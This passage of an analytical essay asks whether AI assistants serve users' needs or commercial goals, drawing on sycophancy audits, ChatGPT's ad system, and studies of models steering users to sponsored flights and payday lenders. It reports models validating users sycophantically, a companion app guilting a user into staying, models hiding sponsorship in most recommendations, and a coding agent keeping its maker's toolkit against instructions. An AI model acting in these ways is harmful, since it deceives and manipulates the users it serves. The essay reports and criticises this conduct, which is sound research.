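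Suppose the student tells her companion app that she has to go and revise, and it replies that it will be lonely without her. She has told the app both that she wants to leave and what would meet her need. If the maker allows such a reply, it cannot claim that her clicks were its only information about her.

The reply does not prove that anyone designed it to keep her from leaving. A model trained on novels and chat logs has processed many reluctant goodbyes, so it might produce one when playing an affectionate character, even without tuning for retention. Researchers could check by comparing the model's farewells before and after its maker selected versions that brought users back. They could also look for companion apps that let users leave without trying to keep them, as the audit's researchers expected of Flourish, one of the apps they included.

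### Sycophancy in 2026

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as less validating than GPT-4o. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite an audit by Kirgis and colleagues that supports this. In 20-turn ChatGPT conversations, the average intensity of praise and sycophancy was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

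Models now pass many of the older sycophancy tests, such as those that check whether a model retracts a correct answer when the user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran such tests on small samples from several 2026 models and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 results. It then tried 10 prompts from ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark for social sycophancy. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's one-sided account of a quarrel in half the cases.

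Klem and Peters used ELEPHANT on a much larger scale. They gave four models 1,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault. They scored each reply separately for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the poster, softening criticism and accepting the poster's framing. They also described 1,000 other conflicts from both sides and counted how often a model cleared both parties of blame. They ran both tests through the consumer apps and through the API, the connection that software developers use.

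| Model | Sycophancy in the consumer app | Sycophancy through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These totals mix serious failures with harmless ones. Validating someone's feelings may simply be kind, and *FIGS* (2026) is a newer benchmark meant to measure sycophancy in long conversations without penalising empathy. Clearing both parties when readers had found one of them at fault is harder to excuse. DeepSeek's model did this in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but in only 43.0% in its app, which accounts for its unusual result. The results also describe the products only as they were when tested, and companies change them often.

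In the three American products, the app was more sycophantic than the API. An app can add standing instructions, memory and other features to the model, so makers may be adding some of the sycophancy when they build the consumer product. Klem and Peters could not identify which feature was responsible. A wish to keep customers would explain the difference, but so would a sincere wish to make the app friendly.

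Some of the remaining sycophancy looks easy to reduce. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that sycophancy had become less common but, when it occurred, came with a greater loss of truthfulness. A simple system-level guardrail cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16. If the guardrail works this well in real products, a lack of know-how can't be what stops companies from reducing sycophancy. Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest that the reason may instead be that users like the corrected model less.

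### Telling the two explanations apart

The GPT-4o episode gives some support to both explanations. The missing-information explanation fits the training stage well. OpenAI had reason to think the signal it added would be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It had no test that would have revealed the side effect.

But OpenAI could have had such a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI says it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Companies decide what to measure, so they can lack information because of their commercial priorities.

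The commercial explanation of the release looks stronger, because daily return was up and OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts. But OpenAI may have sincerely read daily return as a sign of usefulness, which is the reason its spokesperson gave the newspaper for tracking it. The withdrawal is also hard to interpret. OpenAI gave up a version that users had returned to more often, but it may have done so because public ridicule is bad for business.

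How a company acts once it has the missing information is more revealing, particularly if using that information would cost money. In October 2025, when OpenAI already had the safer GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He also said that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the best evidence in the case for the commercial explanation, because OpenAI knew by then what users' approval could hide. However, the 5% goal is only a growth target, and OpenAI could have pursued it without bringing the flattery back.

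OpenAI's later release decisions would be better evidence. In May 2025 it promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. Suppose ten later candidates raised the share of users who came back each day but did badly on the new sycophancy tests. If OpenAI blocked nine, the main problem in April was probably a lack of information. If it released nine, commercial pressure would be the better explanation, since the tests had made little difference.

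An experiment could better separate the effects of missing information and commercial objectives. Researchers could ask product teams to choose between an assistant that gives students finished code and one that gives hints. They would pay half the teams a bonus for daily use and the other half a flat fee, and show half of each group how the students later did in a written exam. If missing information is the main cause, both groups should shift towards hints when they see the exam results. If commercial objectives are the main cause, only the flat-fee teams should switch to hints when they see them.

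## Whether the source of revenue changes what an assistant says

In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users, so a company that sells homework answers can now pay to reach the programming student while she asks about recursion. If the commercial explanation is right, this will cause problems. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer expects developers to shift from optimising the tool for users' needs to optimising users for advertisers' needs. Whether they do depends partly on whether advertisers can pay to change the answer or only to appear beside it.

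### How ChatGPT selects ads

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans see none, and Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI says it shows no ads to anyone it believes to be under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health or politics. By October 2026 the programme had reached 89 countries. Its revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

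The standard ChatGPT ad is a labelled box below the answer. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also trying other placements, such as showing ads while ChatGPT processes a prompt. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that represent a business and talk to users who have clicked on its ad.

Advertisers describe the conversations in which their product might be relevant, rather than buying exact keywords, and OpenAI's system looks for a match. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, lists the "context and intent of the current conversation" among the signals the system uses. If the user has personalisation switched on, the system also uses her past chats and her reactions to earlier ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that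 the system does not use past chats or memories, but according to OpenAI's own pages, that is true only when personalisation is off.

In October OpenAI explained how it matches ads to conversations. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find possible ads. A language model with extra training then interprets the chat and suggests candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that this model infers the user's intent over several turns of conversation, and that an auction follows. This process runs separately from the system that writes the reply.

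OpenAI calls its ad auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". Its help page gives no formula, but in the usual version each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose a homework-answer service bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.8, and a course that makes beginners write their own functions bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. The scores are 2.4 and 2.0, so the homework service wins and pays $2.50 per click. Advertisers can also pay for views or ask the system to find likely buyers, though they still pay by the click for some of those campaigns. None of these quantities depends on whether the student learns anything.

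### Selling to people who explain themselves

OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* points out that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals and explain what matters to them. Human and Watkins complained that needs were not an input to AI, and an ad system that interprets such explanations comes closer to having that input than a feed that counts clicks. If the student mentions her exam, the system could infer that she needs to practise. But its objective would still not include that need, so it could advertise the course or the homework service, whichever scored higher.

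This weakens the informational explanation a little, because OpenAI found it worthwhile to infer people's purposes on a very large scale once advertisers would pay for the result. But purposes are different from needs, and it is much easier to infer that someone is shopping for a tutor than to find out whether she can write a recursive function.

Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the companies' official positions as of May 2026. Anthropic says Claude will remain free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on its answers and no product placements the user did not ask for. Meta discloses no paid placement inside Meta AI's answers, but says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the ads they see across its platforms.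 A chat without ads can therefore still earn advertising revenue. For example, the student could discuss her exam with Meta AI, see no ad there, and come across one for tutoring on Instagram that evening.

Anthropic's promise not to show ads in Claude is also a selling point. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) describes Anthropic's campaign before the Super Bowl, which used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic would lose more by breaking the promise now that it has advertised it. But the company could still withdraw the promise, unlike the legal duties of loyalty that some reformers propose.

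### Models that receive a hint from their operator

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what might happen if a company let sponsors influence its assistant's answers. They had 23 models play a travel-booking assistant. The standing instructions named some sponsoring airlines, chosen at random for each trial, and suggested giving their flights priority, though the model could ignore this. The user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from, one of them sponsored and almost twice as expensive as the other.

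Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and to 48.6% of users who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues then told the models how much money the user had and what commission the company would earn. They described each model's choices with the equation

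log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

where *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. A model with a high α favours the sponsor whatever the stakes, while β measures how much weight it gives to the user's loss and γ how much it gives to the company's gain. Most models had a moderate or high α. They also adjusted more readily to the user's wealth than to the commission. A company would not have to tell its model what a sponsor pays, since the bare request did most of the work.

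When the user had already chosen a flight with an unsponsored airline, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time and did not disclose the sponsorship in 89% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus had been among the most reluctant to recommend the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, so all of these answers would have passed a check for accuracy alone.

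In a test similar to the student's case, each model acted as a study assistant sponsored by homework-help services such as Chegg, and the user brought it a maths problem that it could solve. Every model attempted the problem, but several also recommended a sponsor. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 31% of trials. A student in that position gets a finished answer and an advertisement for a service that provides more of them.

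The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models were only following instructions, as we want them to, and that the cheapest flight is not always the best, because some travellers would pay more for an airline they like. The first point is right about deployed products, since nothing in the experiment shows that ChatGPT or Grok steers its users this way. But obedience doesn't explain why models with the same instructions recommended the sponsored flight anywhere from 28% to 83% of the time. It also doesn't explain why, when Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, frequently in over 90% of trials. The second point doesn't explain the results either, because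 sponsorship was assigned at random, so the better airline was as likely to be the cheap option as the expensive one.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53%. They conclude that the original claims hold up, but only three of their twelve models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original. The rate evidently depends on which models are tested. It also depends on details of measurement. Their first attempt gave a rate of 4.7% because the judge model reached its token limit before giving a verdict.

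In the same study, asking the assistant for a neutral comparison table before its recommendation cut the sponsored share from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models, and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. This is an easy and effective defence for users, at least for flights, where the harm is a higher price that the table makes visible.

It does less for people who don't know what to compare. In another of the experiments, a user in financial distress asked for help from an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in 200 of 200. The count relied on keywords, so it included a few warnings against the lenders, which Maier and colleagues put at under 2%. A table of three payday lenders would help this borrower find the least bad loan. If she needed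 debt advice, she would have to know that before she could ask for it. Maier and colleagues accept that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve the problem.

Agents that choose products on a person's behalf tend to avoid items labelled "Sponsored". *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), in which this tendency weakened when the standing instructions named a booking platform as the party the agent worked for. If that holds generally, a company could influence its agent's choices by telling the agent whom it works for, without telling it to favour anyone.

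### What sponsorship does to people's choices

A biased recommendation matters only if people follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models.

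| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

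When the sponsored books were only listed first, moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference. The large effect came from what the chatbot said about the books. Labels hardly helped, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Most people whom the chatbot tried to persuade reported no bias.

It is less clear that the persuasion hurt anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. Someone who thinks AI should serve wants could fairly say that these readers got books they were content with. But because the sponsorship was random, the promoted books were no worse than the rest on average. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because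 people wouldn't choose its product on merit, and a student choosing between a course and an answer service has more to lose than a reader choosing between two novels.

A company might also fail to notice that sponsorship had changed its assistant's answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early experiment with ads embedded in chatbot replies, instructing the model to serve ads lowered its scores on some standard benchmarks by only about 2%.

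### What auditors have found in ChatGPT

Deployed advertising looks much tamer. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first large audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, and ran more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations. The ads mostly promoted companies rather than particular products, and ChatGPT kept them clearly separate from its answers.

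Accounts with lower incomes saw more ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so a $50,000 difference would more than halve them. The auditors could not tell why, since either advertisers' targeting or differences in what the simulated people talked about could produce this pattern.

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the search-marketing software company SE Ranking, tested only prompts with a commercial purpose and found ads on 25.94% of them. In 96.37% of those cases, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is some evidence that buying an ad does not get a company into the answer, but it is limited because an answer can favour a company without citing it. SE Ranking also found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, although OpenAI says that ads are not eligible to appear near health topics.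 OpenAI may not count all of these commercial prompts as sensitive, but if it does, its filter is failing.

Both studies are consistent with OpenAI's promise that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", but they can't confirm it, because an ad can be visibly separate from an answer and still influence it. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* similarly objects that users cannot check whether OpenAI has subtly tuned the model to favour a product. Auditors can't isolate the effect of ads by comparing a free account with a paid one, because the plans differ in other ways. OpenAI could provide better evidence by giving a random group of free users the same model without ads and letting outsiders compare the answers.

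Even that comparison would miss a slower kind of influence. Suppose OpenAI released whichever version of ChatGPT led people to click on more ads. Everyone would get the same model, whether or not they saw ads, and no advertiser would have influenced any particular answer. The promise would be literally true, yet advertising would have changed what ChatGPT says. There is no public evidence that OpenAI chooses versions this way, but the release records that would show whether it does are private.

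### Free access and trust

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it funds ChatGPT for people who don't pay for it. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to Plus or Pro. A year later, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put the weekly total at 1.2 billion. Serving all these people is expensive, and OpenAI says ads let it offer them faster and more capable models.

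This is a serious argument for anyone who cares about needs, because a subscriber-only service would shut out a student who cannot afford to pay. The income pattern in the audit fits both sides of the dispute, because people on low incomes probably gain the most from free access but may also see the most advertising in return.

OpenAI also reported in March 2026, six weeks into the American test, that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed them, though it did not publish the metrics. Steady trust is consistent with labelled ads below an answer doing little harm, as is the placement result in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. But trust would be a poor warning sign if sponsorship moved into the answers, since most participants in that experiment never noticed the steering.

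### What changes when the user pays

A subscription removes the advertiser, but the company still has other commercial reasons to shape an answer. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o ten months before ChatGPT carried any ads, when the company already cared whether users returned each day. Sycophancy also doesn't follow the source of revenue in any simple way. In Klem and Peters's tests, the app for Claude, which has no ads, was less sycophantic than the ChatGPT app but more sycophantic than Google's Gemini app.

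An assistant can also favour its maker's products when no advertiser is involved. *The Quiet Bundling* examined whose AI service a coding agent builds into the software it writes. Given a free choice, Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's toolkit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time. When the researchers told each agent that the rival's service was the better option, Codex mostly switched and Claude did not. The makers may not have intended this preference, as a model could have seen more examples of its maker's code in training. A customer who needed the better service would be equally badly served either way.

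Ads can also get into a subscriber's answers through outside tools. Agents increasingly use these tools to search and shop, and whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model works from. Many of the tools connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 open servers that offer such tools and found signs of advertising on only 579 (0.57%). Where ads appeared, only 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label. An assistant whose maker accepts no advertising could therefore present a paid recommendation as an ordinary search result, possibly without the subscriber or the maker knowing that anyone had paid for it.

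## Whether a system can take needs as an input

OpenAI's ad system already infers what ChatGPT users are trying to do. Inferring that the programming student needs practice is harder, and it isn't obvious what form that need would take as an input. Researchers have worked on four possibilities. The need could be an entry in a database, a category a model predicts, a sentence a model writes about her, or a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes her messages.

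### Records of needs

In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines what kinds of things a database can describe and how they relate. Soheil Human worked on an ontology of human needs five years before he and Watkins called AI needs-blind. In *Ontology for Representing Human Needs*, Human, Fahrenbach and colleagues (2017) pointed out that information systems did not yet represent the concept of need, and that assessing needs was still laborious and mostly done offline. They proposed a family of ontologies called OpeNeeD and used it to store, enrich and query the results of a needs assessment in a Vienna district.

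A record for the student that followed Human and Watkins's distinction between needs and satisfiers might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Need | Be able to write a recursive function unaided |
| Reason | Written exam in three weeks |
| Current state | Failed a ten-minute test on paper |
| Who says so | The student and her lecturer |
| Possible satisfiers | Practice exercises, tutoring, a study group |

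If the need is kept in a separate field, a program can still detect that it is unmet when she drops out of the study group, and suggest something else. If the database recorded only "needs a tutor", the program would close the case as soon as she had one, whether or not she learned anything.

Social work is the most natural field for such records. Gajderowicz, Fox and Grüninger (2018) based an ontology on requests from participants in Housing First, an approach that gives homeless people housing without first requiring them to accept treatment. They sorted the requests into 57 types of goal and linked each type to one or more of the needs in Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. The ontology was meant to measure how well service providers met their clients' needs, whereas earlier ones had measured how efficiently providers used their resources. *Compass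 Needs Ontology*, by Rosu, Fox and Gajderowicz, presents a similar design that can support referrals, appointments and individual support plans.

These projects show that a computer can store needs without any commercial purpose. But someone has to assess the student and enter the result, because an ontology doesn't identify needs itself. That person also has to make judgements that the stored record doesn't show. Gajderowicz and colleagues infer the need behind a request partly from the client's motivation and demographics, so two people who ask for the same thing may be recorded as having different needs.

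### What a customer will buy next

Meituan is a Chinese platform where people order meals, buy medicine, and book hotels and haircuts. *NEON* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system Meituan deployed to predict its customers' "living needs", the needs that arise in daily life for survival and well-being. The system's inputs include a customer's age, gender, recent clicks and orders, the 50 places she has visited most in the past six months, her current location, the time and the weather. It also uses what similar customers tend to view and buy. A neural network then scores ten possible needs, among them ordering food delivery, eating in a restaurant, booking a hotel and hairdressing.

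All ten are satisfiers that Meituan sells. NEON learned to predict them from more than 7 billion purchases by 65 million users, on the assumption that anyone who bought a takeaway needed one. Someone who needed medicine but could not afford it would not appear in the data as needing it. Lan and colleagues know that purchase histories miss some needs, which they call potential needs, but they estimate these from the behaviour of similar customers, which won't help if nobody in a poor district buys medicine. When they check NEON's output, they treat the distribution of orders as the distribution of real needs, which amounts to equating need with effective demand.

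In a week-long test on about 4.5 million users, Meituan used NEON's scores to help decide how much of the home page each type of service received. The purchase rate for recommended items rose by 1.886%, from about 3.52 to 3.58 per thousand. NEON had a much larger effect when used for pop-up messages on customers' phones. Compared with a rule that promoted popular categories, it raised the number of people who bought a type of service for the first time on the platform by 74%. Some of these people probably needed the service, such as someone with a cold who had not known that Meituan delivers medicine. But the figure would rise just as much if the messages persuaded people to buy beauty treatments they had felt no need for.

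*Open-Set Living Need Prediction with Large Language Models* (Lan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, PIGEON, which drops the ten categories and describes needs in free text. PIGEON first retrieves relevant purchases by the customer and by similar customers. A language model then predicts what the customer needs at that time and place. In one case, a customer who had previously ordered Brazilian barbecue, Japanese bar food and cocktails was on a commercial street at 8 p.m. An older method predicted "good food", while PIGEON predicted leisure and relaxation after work to recover energy. PIGEON's prediction is closer to a need, because a walk in the park might also meet it.

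PIGEON's next step largely undoes this advantage. The researchers give a language model the list of services on the platform and ask it to arrange human needs into three tiers based on Maslow's hierarchy, including only needs that those services can fulfil. The model then rewrites its guess to fit this framework, which excludes any need that Meituan sells nothing to meet. The researchers judged PIGEON mainly by whether it predicted what people went on to buy. From a list of about 2,000 services, its top 20 suggestions included the purchased one 16.6% of the time in Beijing and 14.9% in Shanghai, compared with 13.3% and 12.3% for the best earlier method. This is an improvement at predicting purchases, but the measure would count it as a failure if a customer who needed to save money stayed at home.

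Haller, Meidan and colleagues (2025), in *ImpReSS*, extend the idea to customer support. Their system reads a support conversation, diagnoses the problem and recommends types of product that might solve it. They explicitly look for users' needs instead of their preferences, and they don't assume that the user wants to buy anything. They also say that the system supports "business growth". On 224 synthetic conversations about everyday problems, its first suggestion was right 72% of the time. One conversation is about a snoring partner, and the correct answer is sleep headphones. Headphones may well help the person complaining, but heavy snoring can be a symptom of sleep apnoea. In that case the partner needs a doctor, and a product catalogue doesn't include doctors.

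### Inferring motives from behaviour

Zhao and colleagues' method, behavior latticing, is not tied to a catalogue. It writes down its conclusions about people's motives in sentences. When applied to computer use, it works as follows:

1. Software takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, and a model turns them into short factual observations.
2. At the end of each day, a second model looks for groups of observations that recur, conflict or contradict one another. For each group it writes an "insight" about the person's motives and lists the evidence.
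3. The same model then groups the daily insights and writes broader ones that hold across several days.

The researchers call the structure a lattice because one observation can support several insights or none. In their example, Amy asks ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretically grounded, then tells it the result is too pretentious. The model infers from this and similar episodes that she wants to write faster with AI but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice. It combines this with evidence from other settings to infer that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible.

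Zhao and colleagues first tested whether people recognised themselves in such insights. Nine participants gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, half for insights and half for statements from an earlier system that mostly reports facts. The insights scored much higher on depth, meaning how much they revealed something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37), but lower on accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The researchers conclude that the extra depth did not sacrifice accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This conclusion is too generous, because with nine people a real loss of accuracy could easily miss the threshold, and some loss is to be expected when a model interprets facts instead of reporting them. People also tend to accept vague descriptions of their own character, as the popularity of horoscopes suggests, so the insights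 may be less accurate than their ratings suggest.

They then built an AI agent called Dawn, which uses the insights to decide how to help. Dawn picks tasks from the person's day where personal knowledge seems useful, retrieves the two most relevant insights for each task and proposes something it could do. One student was writing a report on AI and social media. A baseline agent given information only about the task proposed an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched between platforms when work felt uncertain, so it proposed dividing the report into small steps with planned breaks.

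Twelve other people let Dawn observe their computer use for at least four days. They gave 140 ratings of proposed actions across 35 tasks, half for Dawn and half for the baseline. On a scale from 1 to 7, they scored Dawn's proposals higher for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84, p = 0.01) and the same for immediate usefulness (both 4.87). This is the most encouraging result so far for needs-aware AI, because it suggests that an assistant can pay attention to needs without becoming less useful. But the participants were rating proposals, and nobody checked weeks later whether those proposals had met a need. Dawn and the baseline tried to carry out some of the proposals and completed 72% of those, and participants rated the quality between somewhat poor and neutral. Participants also judged their own needs, so the study measured something closer to informed preferences than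 to needs they might not recognise.

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer needs from a single question. The researchers built a simulated town with five characters, where a user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. Before answering, the system lists what else the user might want to know and estimates the gap between that and the literal question on a scale from 0 to 1. This score limits how many facts the system may look up. A score of 0.1 allows none, and 0.7 allows three.

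On 100 questions, AURA's answers scored 0.804 for covering the unstated need, compared with 0.733 for a standard agent that looks things up as it goes. AURA did best when a question about someone's location concealed a question about whether they were available, but it scored 0.09 lower than the standard agent on questions involving hidden goals. That is discouraging, because the student's exam is also a goal she hasn't mentioned. Questions with higher gap scores also tended to benefit less from a lookup, so the score was a poor guide to how much one would help. AURA said more than the standard agent, and human raters scored its answers lower for factual accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge all this and say that nothing in the paper is evidence that the method works outside such simulations. They ran the main tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might do better.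 But AURA infers what a user would like to know, which is an unstated want and may not point to a need.

### What models encode about their users

A language model might represent facts about its user even if no one designed it to. As it processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the user from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property.

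In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from 2023, using conversations in which language models played users of different ages, genders, levels of education and social classes. The probes identified these traits with accuracies between 94% and 98%. When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted its activations towards those for a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

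The probes' high accuracies are weak evidence that the model represents its user internally. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier only on short sequences of words from the same conversations, and it scored between 92% and 98%. The role-played users had been written to reveal their traits, so almost any method could detect them from the text. Garg concludes that the probes can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. This criticism doesn't apply to the Hawaii result, which shows that activations of this kind can change an answer. It is unclear how often they do so when nobody alters them.

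Activations can also contain information that doesn't affect the answer. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examined prompts that ended with a man's or a woman's name. A probe identified the gender of the name with up to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, yet the name had no effect on what the model wrote. Phrasing associated with one gender did affect it. The paper attributes the difference to how the network routes the information, since the network encodes both the gender of the name and the phrasing, but only the phrasing influences the output.

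These studies looked for demographic traits. To look for needs, researchers would have to label conversations with something like each student's result on the ten-minute test. Their probe would also have to predict those labels better than a classifier given only the words, because a student who writes "I don't get recursion at all" has already stated the need.

### How necessary is practice?

Even a system that knew the student lacked the skill would have to work out what would give it to her. Human and Watkins recommend Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for this. Suppose 80% of students who practise pass the exam and 30% of those who don't. Under two assumptions, these rates are enough to calculate both probabilities:

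PN = (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.625

PS = (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71

One assumption is exogeneity. It means that students who practise and students who don't are alike in everything else that affects their results, as they would be if a coin toss had decided who practised. The other is monotonicity, which means that practice never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have passed. Any 100 students then divide up as follows:

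| Type of student | Number |
|---|---|
| Passes with or without practice | 30 |
| Passes only with practice | 50 |
| Fails with or without practice | 20 |

If all 100 students practise, 80 pass, and 50 of those 80 would have failed without practice, so the probability of necessity is 50/80, or 0.625. If none of them practise, 70 fail, and 50 of those 70 would have passed with practice, so the probability of sufficiency is 50/70, or about 0.71. An assistant advising a student who hasn't yet sat the exam should use the 50 in 100 chance that practice will decide whether she passes, because the other two probabilities depend on knowing how she did.

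Monotonicity is the less important assumption. Suppose some students exhaust themselves by practising and fail as a result. The same pass rates allow for up to 20 such students in every 100. If there were 20, another 70 would pass only with practice, so the probability of necessity would be 0.875 and the probability of sufficiency would be 1. The original figures are therefore lower bounds if monotonicity is not assumed.

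The figures can be worthless if exogeneity fails. Suppose keen students pass 90% of the time and the others 20% of the time, whether or not they practise. If six in seven of those who practise are keen, but only one in seven of those who don't, the pass rates are 80% with practice and 30% without. Practice has no effect, so both probabilities are actually zero. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. A developer would have to assign practice at random, or measure keenness and adjust for it.

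Even with correct figures, the probability of necessity measures how necessary a satisfier is, not the need it serves. If the university introduced good tutoring and 60% of students who didn't practise now passed, the probability of necessity for practice would fall to 0.25, although the students would need competence as much as before. Similarly, bread has a low probability of necessity for nutrition where rice is plentiful. Someone also has to choose passing the exam as the outcome that matters before the probability can be calculated.

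### Why knowing a need is not enough

Meituan's systems take what the company calls needs as an input and use it to sell more. Adding a need to the input doesn't change the objective, so the extra information can make the result worse for the user. Suppose an assistant earns $3 when a student buys homework answers and $4 when she buys a practice course, and without further information it estimates a 10% chance of selling either. Recommending the course brings in 40 cents on average and recommending the answers 30 cents, so the assistant recommends the course. Its input then shows that this student has failed the test and has an exercise due at midnight. Such students buy the answers 30% of the time and the course 12% of the time. The averages are now 90 cents for the answers and 48 cents for the course, so the assistant recommends the answers, which serve her worse.

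In Dawn, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues put the insights into the prompt and had the model use them in choosing how to help. Its proposals improved without retraining. Models that follow instructions can therefore act on a need once someone describes it and asks them to. This makes needs-aware AI technically easier than Human and Watkins could have expected in 2022, when they had mainly narrow AI in mind. But whoever writes the instructions decides what the model does with the need, and a sponsor could instruct it to use the same insights to choose the best moment for a sale.

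### Error, surveillance and manipulation

One of Dawn's participants had spent time cooking with friends. The system inferred that this was in tension with his research and implied that the tension was harmful, which led him to wonder, "Do I have a problem?" He agreed that the two activities competed for his time but not that this was bad. By Deci and Ryan's account, cooking with friends meets a need for relatedness, so the system may have treated one need as an obstacle to another. A second participant was on spring break during the study and found that the system's insights described who she was that week.

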